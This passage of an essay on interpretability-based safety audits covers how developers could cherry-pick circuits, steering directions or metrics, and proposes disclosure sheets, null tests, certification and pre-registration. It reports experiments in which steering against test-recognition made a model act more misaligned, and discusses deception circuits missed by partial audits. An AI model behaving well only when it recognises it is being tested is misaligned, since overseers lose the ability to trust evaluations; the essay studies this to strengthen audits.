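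Among the studies discussed here, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments provide the most relevant real evidence. If the developer had reported only a steering direction that led to no misaligned actions, an auditor could have concluded that the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising tests. The direction that produced the most misaligned actions suggests that it partly did. The smaller differences between directions are less informative. A direction that produced no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios could still have a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which might be no different from the true rate of a direction that produced two.

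The results also depended on the choice of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases). In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of the same model, which misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 when steered against some directions. A developer could have used the financial-crime results alone to argue that recognising tests had no effect on the model's behaviour.

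The results also differed between models. According to Hua, steering had little effect on how often Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering made that model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the evaluations suggested, or it might recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which it would also do in real use. A developer could therefore report an experiment fully and still emphasise the more comfortable of two conclusions about safety.

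A developer can also influence an audit's conclusion by choosing which parts of the model to examine. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The report is true, but such a circuit could be in the other 70 percent. In a similar example, a team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding label. In both cases, the auditor would need to know what the team hadn't examined.

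### What an outside auditor sees

Someone who reads only a system card has roughly what Hinns and colleagues call explanation-only access, so they can't count the results the developer left out. The account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is fuller than a developer who wanted to cherry-pick would have provided. Anthropic reported directions that made the model misbehave, directions that didn't, the random controls, and the scenarios in which steering had no effect. Readers still can't tell whether the researchers tried other directions first. Anthropic found six of the features through what it calls ad hoc methods, such as inspecting which features were active when the model remarked on being tested.

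Outside evaluators can test some of a developer's claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its own view of how much the model could speed up AI research. But evaluators don't always test the released model. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious choice when looking for dangerous capabilities, but it could be a problem for an analysis of internals, because a circuit found in one version may not exist in another.

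Outsiders also question the developer's reasoning. According to a section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, partly because the AI systems that evaluated the model came largely from the same model family and may have agreed because they shared assumptions. It adds that this doesn't show the model is unsafe. A careful reader can criticise a published report in this way, but not an analysis that nobody has mentioned.

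Anthropic's practice audit suggests that an auditor's access can matter a lot. The one team without the training data was the only team that failed, and the other three made their breakthrough when they found the relevant documents in that data. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, especially since a real model's problems may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

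Auditors may soon get more access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts based inside the company. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. How much these measures would help against cherry-picking depends on whether auditors can see the analyses that a developer ran and rejected. An embedded evaluator who saw only finished reports would have the same problem as an outside reader of the system card.

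Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies can use selective transparency to actively mislead people. They point out that companies heavily influence interpretability research, publish more selectively than universities, and often have financial conflicts of interest. As an example of misuse, they cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed in written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. They call this claim false.

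That claim exaggerated the whole field's achievements, which is different from choosing a favourable circuit. Sharkey and colleagues' warning doesn't accuse any developer of choosing circuits this way. The concern therefore rests on developers' motive and opportunity, and on how easily auditors might accept the evidence they receive.

### When an auditor receives the wrong evidence

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how an auditor uses internal evidence, including evidence irrelevant to the case. The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, asked to write reports on 60 passages from laws and other AI governance documents, identifying who was required to do what and citing evidence for each finding.

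Yoo gave the auditor different evidence about the same passages. Some was surface evidence, such as key sentences from the passage. The rest was internal evidence, taken from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This included labels for active sparse autoencoder features and words that the model's intermediate layers seemed to favour. In one condition, Yoo swapped in internal evidence from another passage without telling the auditor. The ten conditions produced 600 reports.

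Human reviewers scored the reports from the four main conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
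| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, averaging 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. It was especially likely to cite the readable feature labels, and did so for 95.9 percent of those it received from the wrong passage. Of the 60 reports based on the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

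Some of these figures are less striking than they first appear. Misuse averaged 5.00 on a scale that ends at 5, so every report based on the wrong evidence got the maximum, and the 39 are just the reports that were mostly correct. The auditor could read the passage in every condition, which is probably how it reached correct conclusions despite the irrelevant evidence. The wrong evidence still made reports less correct than surface evidence did in 54 of the 60 cases.

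Yoo's experiment was easier than a real safety audit because there was a passage to read that contained the answer. A safety auditor has no such passage, so they have to check wrong or selective internal evidence against behavioural tests, which may be ambiguous. The experiment also tested a cruder problem, since the swapped evidence was irrelevant, while a favourable circuit would be both relevant and true. An auditor who doesn't notice that evidence comes from the wrong case seems unlikely to notice when relevant evidence is incomplete.

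Yoo's separate patching experiment on Gemma shows how a favourable choice could arise. Yoo looked for where the model distinguishes how binding a rule is, for instance whether the rule requires something or merely permits it. With one prompt format, two layers had a large enough effect to pass Yoo's threshold. When Yoo swapped the order of the possible answers, a third layer passed too. With a differently worded prompt, no layer passed. A developer could report only the first format and claim to have located a mechanism, or report only the differently worded prompt and claim to have found none.

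Yoo didn't test human auditors. An experienced auditor might be more suspicious than a small language model, especially if they knew a developer had chosen the evidence. But they might have less time to check it, and the technical detail of a circuit could make it harder for them to see what was missing.

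## What should a circuit claim disclose?

An auditor can't judge a circuit without knowing how the developer found it and what the developer thinks it shows. Some researchers want developers to state the assumptions behind a circuit claim, and others want them to report the settings of the experiment. Both would help, but a developer could disclose all of this and still leave out the analyses that gave less convenient results.

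### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to explain why their evidence supports their causal claims, as economists have to. For example, economists who claim that a training course raised wages might compare people who took the course with people who didn't. This comparison supports the claim only if the two groups would have earned about the same without the course. A condition like this, which must hold for a result to establish a causal claim, is called an identification assumption.

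Lin and Liu ask researchers to do five things:

- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only describes an association.
- Name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the experiment to the causal claim.
- List the assumptions in a section of their own, with reasons to believe each one.
- For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it.
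- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The paper's introduction is less demanding than this list, because it asks researchers to test or stress only one core assumption.

Lin and Liu name three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means the components in the circuit account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means patching doesn't switch on a dormant parallel pathway. Metric sufficiency means the measured output reflects the property the claim is about.

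These assumptions can fail. GPT-2's backup heads violate pathway exclusivity because they partly take over when researchers disable a name mover head. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads also violates circuit completeness.

### Why a high score doesn't settle the claim

Lin and Liu summarise their position as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric such as faithfulness measures what happened when researchers intervened on the model, but it doesn't establish that their proposed mechanism caused it.

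The toy lending model scores applicants as 2·income + 3·group. When the clean and corrupted applicants differ only in income, they score 5 and 3, and the circuit {income} is 100 percent faithful even though the model also uses group.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a second test called completeness, which disables the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A perfect circuit scores 0. Giving the income term its corrupted value lowers the clean applicant's score to 3, so

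completeness of {income} = (3 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0

The circuit scores perfectly on both tests, although it leaves out the feature with the larger weight. Circuit completeness in Lin and Liu's sense does not hold for the model as a whole, despite the perfect completeness score. Barez and colleagues define completeness differently again, as how much of the behaviour the identified components explain, so a developer who reports a circuit as "complete" needs to say which meaning applies.

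Metric sufficiency can fail in the same example. Suppose income and group can each only be 0 or 1, and the lender approves every applicant who scores above 2.5. The clean and corrupted applicants score 5 and 3, so both get the loan. An applicant from the other group with an income of 1 scores 2 and is refused. Income accounts for the whole difference in score between the first two applicants, but group alone decides who gets a loan.

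Lin and Liu identify a similar gap for steering with sparse autoencoder features, one of the methods Anthropic used to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. If steering against a feature changes the model's behaviour, the feature matters causally. But the feature may combine several simpler ones, so its label could be misleading.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them partially, and none included a test that could have falsified an assumption. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. The other two were mainly critiques of validation methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and a single person coded them, so they don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

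They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. They call this result robust, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. An abstract wouldn't normally show whether the paper has such a section, so the coders would probably have found none either way. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point, despite its size, because it searched the main texts.

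The two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all for only 57 percent of the papers. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.26. When another coder repeated the exercise, κ between that coder's answers and the settled ones was 0.08. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score for an identification assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They argue that the disagreement supports their case, because coders would agree if papers stated their assumptions clearly. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts are the wrong place to look.

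Some of the paper's remarks about other work are hard to reconcile. It faults Wang and colleagues, who published the circuit for the task about names in 2023, for not addressing a criticism that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. It also credits Makelov and colleagues with showing that a patched direction may not be the one a behaviour depends on, but elsewhere lists them among researchers who assumed that it was. These slips are a reason to be cautious about how the audit coded individual papers, but they don't affect the case for disclosure, because a causal claim depends on its assumptions no matter how many papers state them.

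The norm would do less to prevent cherry-picking. A developer could pick the most reassuring of 20 analyses and list all its assumptions. The norm also applies only to researchers who use causal language, so a developer could avoid it by describing a circuit as "associated with" refusals and leaving the auditor to infer that the circuit causes them. Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS to add their requirements to submission checklists, but developers don't submit system cards to conferences.

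### Making a study possible to audit

Lan and colleagues begin with the conflicting studies of small networks trained on group operations. The first two studies both passed peer review, but their methods prevented a direct comparison, so an outsider who had read only those two would have had no good way to choose between them.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to report their interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recalculate the results. For audits of patching studies, they also require the model version, prompts, random seeds and metrics. They warn about studies that show only favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, and recommend testing on random or complete data and reporting negative cases.

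They illustrate an audit with an invented medical model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Researchers claim to have used patching to find the components responsible for the flagging. The auditors reproduce the main plots with new seeds and confirm that the corrupted descriptions are realistic. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between urgent and non-urgent, several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim until the researchers repeat the study with a better metric.

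The auditors in this story could recalculate the result because they had the model, the prompts and the code. Someone who reads a system card usually has none of these. If the report named the metric, that reader could at least ask for the logit difference.

Lan and colleagues take their precedents from biology and medicine. Biology's MIAME standard sets out the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and reproduce it. Medicine's GRADE framework rates the quality and certainty of studies. An auditor could use a list like MIAME to see what a developer did, and a rating like GRADE to help decide how far to rely on that work. Lan and colleagues don't provide evidence of how much these standards improved research.

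Lan and colleagues also propose continuous review, in which researchers keep examining a study after publication. Criticisms and failed replications are often scattered across forums and social media. In one case, a researcher retested the circuit for the task about names with a different method, recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and posted the result as a forum comment. They want a shared platform where people can post such results, debate draft guidelines and trace which claims depend on which assumptions. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would notify everyone following the claims that relied on it.

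Nobody has tested the platform yet. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with the proposal, describe the discussion as largely conceptual. Continuous review would also work best for models that outsiders can inspect, because only then could they run the analyses a developer had left out.

### Small settings that change the answer

Some settings that matter look too minor to mention. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained language models to write steps of logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. They picked the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit.

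On problems that both models solved, the overlap between the two sets of heads was 0.666, or about eight heads in common out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. A developer who reported the first figure could truthfully say that the two models used mostly the same heads, and readers would need to know the tie-breaking rule to see how little that meant.

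Hinns and colleagues noticed the same problem with counterfactual explanations. Any way of breaking a tie is arbitrary, so they don't treat a tie as evidence of cherry-picking. But they regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking is too crude.

An overlap score also needs a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, the most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the model with 75 percent of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so a score of 0.80 there would be only slightly better than chance.

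Other choices mattered less. Sheng and Fu compared models that began reinforcement learning from different earlier versions, and ranked these starting points by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same whether they merged or separated two parts of each attention head, but it changed when they set a stricter limit on how much performance a circuit could lose. They therefore recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule, the threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, the random baseline, how they represented attention heads, and the level at which they compared circuits.

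Researchers who use mean ablation should also report how many prompts they used to calculate the replacement averages. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the circuit for the task about names rose steadily with that number.

Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring seeds and compute budgets, which applies to the search for circuits too. They also want software developers to let users control every seed and to minimise other sources of randomness. A regulator could go further and agree with experts on standard contrasts and metrics for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

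### A disclosure sheet

These proposals can be combined into a single sheet that a developer could attach to a circuit claim. The last column gives the source of each item. "Inferred" means that none of the proposals includes the item in this form, but the experiments with circuits and counterfactuals give a reason to add it.

| Item | What the developer discloses | Freedom it closes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
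| Behaviour | The exact behaviour, model version and set of prompts | Presenting a narrow result as a broad one | Lan and colleagues |
| Claim | Whether it is causal, what it assumes and what follows if an assumption fails | Letting readers draw a causal conclusion that the experiment doesn't support | Lin and Liu |
| Contrast | The clean and corrupted inputs, and why they suit the question | Choosing inputs that share an awkward feature, which hides its role | Inputs from Lan and colleagues; the reason is inferred |
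| Corruption | The replacement values, the sample behind any averages, and the direction and positions of the patch | Changing the replacement until the score improves | Lan and colleagues; the details are inferred from Miller and colleagues |
| Metric | The formula, including how it averages over prompts | Switching to a more flattering measure | Lan and colleagues; the averaging is inferred from Miller and colleagues |
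| Granularity | The units of the circuit and how strictly the test isolates them | Using coarse units or a lenient test to make a circuit look stable or faithful | Units from Sheng and Fu; the isolation is inferred |
| Threshold | The cutoff, the rule for ties and a random baseline | Adding or dropping borderline components | Sheng and Fu |
| Seeds and budget | All seeds, when the developer chose them, and the number of search steps | Repeating the search until it returns a convenient circuit | Hinns and colleagues |
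| Unreported analyses | How many other analyses the developer ran on this behaviour, and their results | Reporting one favourable analysis out of many | Inferred; extends the call by Lan and colleagues for negative cases |

For the circuit {income} in the toy lending model, an honest sheet might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The score that the model 2·income + 3·group gives an applicant |
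| Claim | Causal: income accounts for the whole difference in score between these two applicants. It assumes that nothing else differs between them. If group differed too, the claim would fail. |
| Contrast | Income 1, group 1 against income 0, group 1. Chosen to find out how the model responds to income within one group. It can't detect an effect of group. |
| Corruption | Terms outside the circuit take the corrupted applicant's values |
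| Metric | Share of the difference in score that the circuit reproduces: (5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 100% |
| Granularity | Whole terms of the formula, with every term outside the circuit corrupted |
| Threshold | The smallest circuit that is 100% faithful. There were no ties. No random baseline, since the search tried every circuit. |
| Seeds and budget | No random choices. The search tried all four possible circuits. |
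| Unreported analyses | Two. {income} was 0% faithful when only group changed and 40% faithful when both changed. |

Disclosing the contrast and the unreported analyses does the most to prevent a misunderstanding here. An expert could work out from the contrast alone that the group could not have appeared. A less experienced reader might miss this, but would probably notice that the same circuit scored 0 percent in another test.

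The last row also makes a selective report riskier for a dishonest developer. If a rule had required Bob to list the other explanations he generated for Alice, he would have had to either mention the one about gender or lie. An auditor still couldn't prove from the sheet alone that the list was complete, but the company's computer logs or an employee could contradict a false entry.

How strongly a favourable result supports a claim also depends on how many analyses were run. If each analysis has a 10 percent chance of making a troublesome model look benign, the auditor should expect about two benign results from 20 analyses of such a model. A single benign result among the 20 would be no evidence that the model is safe, though it might look persuasive if the report left out the other 19.

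### The cost of disclosure

A developer who records experiments as they happen could fill in most of the sheet with little extra work, but testing the assumptions would take more. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability results on five dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. They want researchers to report all five, including failures and comparisons with simpler methods. But they warn that the full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies, partly because it requires experiments with human participants.

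Developers use the sheet to report the analyses they ran, and they don't have to run every reasonable one. This limits the work but gives them an incentive to run fewer analyses. A developer who ran only one would have nothing to put in the last row, so its report would look cleaner than that of a developer who ran 20 and found that the results varied. An auditor could reduce this problem by requiring a few contrasts from everyone, including at least one that changes the feature of most concern.

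A long list could also hide a troubling result. Researchers run many experiments to fix bugs or try out settings, and an auditor couldn't read thousands of entries. The structured format that Lan and colleagues recommend would help, since the auditor could sort the analyses by contrast or result. Some details, such as prompts that elicit dangerous instructions, may be unsafe to publish. A developer could show these to an auditor in confidence, but readers of the public report would then have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

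### When a checklist creates false confidence

A completed sheet can make weak evidence look rigorous. Yoo's automated auditor cited internal evidence from the wrong passage almost as readily as evidence from the right one, and a human auditor might be similarly impressed by nine filled rows. In the heart attack example, the study passed every check until the auditors examined the metric, so it would have passed a checklist without that item.

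Lan and colleagues respond that passing an audit should raise confidence in a study without settling whether it is correct. Lin and Liu expect some researchers to write empty boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Their proposal may encourage boilerplate, because it includes templates that researchers can copy. An auditor learns very little from a statement such as "We assume that patching activates no parallel pathways." If the developer adds that disabling the main component left 70 percent of the behaviour intact, the auditor has a reason to doubt the assumption.

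Some researchers may see interpretability as engineering and consider a method good enough if it works. Lan and colleagues reply that people still have to define what "works" means and test it under realistic conditions. Lin and Liu would exempt work that makes no causal claim, but that exemption would rarely apply in a safety audit. A developer who offers a circuit as a reason to expect good behaviour in real use is relying on a causal claim, even if the report avoids causal language.

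### Fixing standards too early

Researchers still disagree about basic choices such as which replacement values to use, so a standard could make a mistake permanent. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise at any time. They also argue that an audit system shouldn't be trusted until people have refined it in practice. They expect particular techniques to change quickly but general approaches such as activation patching to last.

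Their heart attack example shows why the distinction between disclosing a choice and prescribing one matters. The auditors reject the study because it used probability instead of the logit difference, but the logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like an improvement. Requiring the logit difference would prevent developers from choosing probability to make a circuit look better, but it would also commit them to a metric with this weakness. If developers instead had to name their metric and report any others they had calculated, the rule would remain useful if researchers later found a better metric.

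Hinns and colleagues prefer fixed standards in fields such as banking because disclosure leaves the provider free to choose. That argument is strongest where experts already agree on a reasonable method, and for circuits they mostly don't. Regulators could start by requiring disclosure, then standardize individual items once there is good evidence for a particular choice. They could set a rule for breaking ties early, because the specific rule matters less than preventing anyone from picking one after seeing the results. The choice of contrast should probably stay open longer, because it depends on what the auditor wants to know.

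## What can be tested beyond what is disclosed?

The disclosure sheet works only if the developer fills it in honestly. An auditor can run some tests without relying on the developer's word, and can set rules that limit which analyses the developer can choose.

### Would the method find something in a random network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported activity in the salmon's brain that matched the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Many of its methods, including circuit discovery, can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

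The paper proposes a null test. The auditor makes B copies of the network, gives each one random weights, runs the same method on every copy and scores the explanations it returns. The p-value, which is low when chance is an unlikely cause of the result, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so that many are just enough to meet the usual 5 percent standard if none of them matches the real network.

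The paper ran this test on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes labelled parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies. These results don't show how many published circuits would fail, because the paper didn't run the test on circuits.

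The result also depends on what the auditor randomises. Giving the whole network random weights tests whether training mattered, while randomising one block tests whether that block mattered. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls its choice of comparison one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test requires a result to beat the highest threshold from several kinds of randomisation. An auditor could require the same, so that a developer can't pick the weakest comparison.

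A fair comparison must also repeat any selection that produced the result. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), researchers sorted 2,000 examples into four groups and looked for clusters of attention heads in each. The best group scored 0.191. Taking the best of four favours high scores, so they also sorted the examples at random ten times and took the best of four each time. Those scores averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The paper reports the probability of such a result by chance as zero, but with only ten random groupings, the formula above gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

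By the same logic, an auditor should compare the best of a developer's 20 analyses with the best of 20 on each random network, which is impossible if the developer mentions only one. Even a perfect null test would pass most cherry-picked circuits, because it rejects only explanations that reflect nothing the network learned, and a cherry-picked circuit reflects part of what the network learned while omitting another part.

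### Testing a circuit's properties

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. The researchers let the circuit win between 40 and 60 percent of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
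- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had built by hand into small transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, and another passed only minimality. The other two, both from GPT-2, failed all three tests. One was for the task about names and the other for the task about later years. The circuit for later years was just as faithful after losing about half its connections.

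Shi and colleagues also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The researchers conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

A developer could exploit the equivalence test by using fewer prompts, because a circuit passes unless the data show that it differs from the model. A circuit at the edge of the tolerance beats the model on 40 percent of prompts, so it would lose on five out of five random prompts 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8 percent of the time. This is above the 5 percent significance threshold, so a test with five prompts can never produce a significant failure, even for a circuit that always loses. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real differences, so an auditor should set the number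 of prompts.

The auditor should also set the replacement values. When the researchers used activations from similar prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros.

Later work shows how much the conclusion can depend on which test a developer reports. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran 160 tests of their circuits' performance and corrected for the number of tests. All six tests involving random baselines gave significant results, but none of the 20 on circuit quality did. A developer could have reported only the comparison with random circuits, which was the easiest to pass.

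These tests also can't detect a feature that never varies. In the toy lending model, 2·income + 3·group, suppose every applicant in the test belongs to group 1. The circuit {income} reproduces every score exactly. Replacing each applicant's income with 0 gives everyone a score of 3, from which their original scores can't be inferred. The circuit also has no unnecessary parts, so it has all three ideal properties even though it leaves out group.

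### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a mathematical guarantee to limit how much a developer can gain by rerunning a search on slightly different prompts. Their procedure works with any search method:

- Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
- Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
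- Include a component if it reliably appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than that share.
- Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

For image models, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Any given example is missing from 60 percent of the runs, so changing it can affect at most 40 percent of them. A component that appeared in 95 percent of runs would still appear in at least 55 percent, which is a majority. Changing two examples could affect 64 percent of runs, and the majority might be lost. In general, the guarantee covers

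r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

changes, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. Here r = 1.

The paper describes this guarantee as the certified circuit staying unchanged, but its proof shows only that the majority doesn't flip. Suppose a search always includes a component unless the data it runs on contain one unusual photograph. The component appears in every run on the original dataset. If adding the photograph to the dataset reduces that to 60 percent of runs, below the required 95 percent, the procedure abstains and the component drops out of the certified circuit.

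For GPT-2, the researchers deleted more examples and reported guarantees covering 8 to 59 changes. On two of the three tasks, they deleted each prompt with probability 0.99. If they did this with the 100 prompts per task that their appendix describes, runs kept one prompt on average, and about 37 percent kept none. A guarantee against 59 changes would then mostly reflect how little of the dataset each search used.

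Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On the three GPT-2 tasks, they were as accurate as circuits from an ordinary search but had 58, 38 and 75 percent fewer connections. In an image-recognition network, they recognised 95 percent of the images in their class, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the figures were 94 and 60 percent.

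The image results are weaker evidence than they look. The full model recognised only 7 percent of the difficult photographs, so a circuit that recognised 94 percent wasn't reproducing the model's behaviour. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100 percent on crocodiles.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the model, metric, search method or replacement values. It also starts from the dataset the developer chose. If that dataset contains 100 pairs of applicants who differ only in income, a guarantee against nine changes covers only datasets that keep at least 91 of those pairs. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

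### When a readable stand-in can be certified

A network's own components are often hard to interpret, so researchers often study a replacement network instead. This can be a sparse autoencoder, like those Anthropic used in its audits, which rebuilds the model's activations from features, or a transcoder, which rebuilds the output of an MLP block from similar features. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are when someone rewords a sentence in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

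For each sentence, researchers computed the activations of several paraphrases and searched the range they spanned for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. They measured the overlap between the strongest features before and after this change as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Across replacement networks from five model families, overlap in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70 when the paraphrases swapped one word for a synonym, and between 0.05 and 0.38 when a language model reworded the sentence.

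One sentence asked how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features were about biology, and the attack removed all four. An auditor who relied on these features might then have considered the request harmless. However, the search can stop at points that no real sentence produces, so the result shows that the features are fragile near real sentences, but not that a particular paraphrase would fool an auditor. GPT-2 also changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the paraphrases with a single synonym, so some of the changes in features may have accurately reflected changes in the model's behaviour.

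Ladner and Althoff also show how to certify an interpretation, which takes two guarantees. First, the replacement must stay close to the original. They call it δ-equivalent over a range of activations if no number in its output differs from the original's by more than δ. Verification software calculates an upper limit on this difference by tracking the whole range through both networks. Second, the features must be stable. A feature among the 20 strongest is certain to stay among them if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Stability alone isn't enough, because a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be stable but useless to the auditor.

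An auditor could therefore certify a feature-based interpretation if δ is small and the features it relies on are among those that can't drop out. Ladner and Althoff don't say how small δ has to be, and the second condition is still hard to meet. Training a GPT-2 autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified difference by about 90 percent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to remain. The guarantees also apply only to one layer and a limited range of activations. Ladner and Althoff have a plan for linking the guarantees across a whole model, but the ranges they can currently verify are too small.

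The developer still chooses the replacement network. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for something unsafe, and they cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. A developer could therefore train several and certify one that lacks the unsafe feature.

### Declaring the analysis in advance

An auditor can also limit cherry-picking by requiring a developer to name its analysis before seeing any results, so that it can't run 20 and report the most convenient. In the earlier example of 20 independent analyses, this would cut the chance of a falsely reassuring report from 88 percent to 10 percent. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many published findings in their field turned out to be false positives.

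*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies the idea to claims about how a model behaves. An AI agent forms a hypothesis and runs a single test that it declared beforehand. A separate agent, which has no record of the first agent's work, then tries to refute the claim with 100 new queries. The claim survives only if the result is significant. If 20 false claims reached this stage, about one would pass at a 5 percent significance threshold.

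Testing on fresh queries can show that a good score was luck, but not that the developer chose the analysis to get that score. A developer that declared the circuit {income} and a contrast within group 1 would get the same perfect score on any new applicants from that group. It could also run the analysis privately and declare it only after seeing a convenient result. Requiring the declaration before the model finishes training would make this harder, although the developer could still try the analysis on an earlier version.

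### Reporting the whole range

Developers could instead run every reasonable analysis and report how much the results vary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured this variation for circuits and set a threshold in advance for how much disagreement would count as a problem. It reduced each circuit to a simple claim about which broad band of layers was most responsible for the behaviour. Even among circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs of defensible analyses disagreed on this claim, which was above the threshold.

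A summary of the range can mislead too. When the paper pooled circuits of all sizes, discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones (73 percent of pairs versus 68 percent). But every random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touched every component in the model, so these large circuits all supported the same claim. Among circuits of the same size, discovered ones disagreed less often than random ones (27 percent of pairs versus 38 percent).

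Someone also has to decide which analyses count as reasonable. If the developer decides, it can fill the range with near-duplicates. In the toy model, nine contrasts that change only income and one that changes only group would give {income} an average faithfulness of 90 percent. Listing the results by contrast would reveal the single score of 0. An auditor or regulator could prevent this by choosing the contrasts, but the range would still omit any they overlooked.

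### A contrast chosen by the auditor

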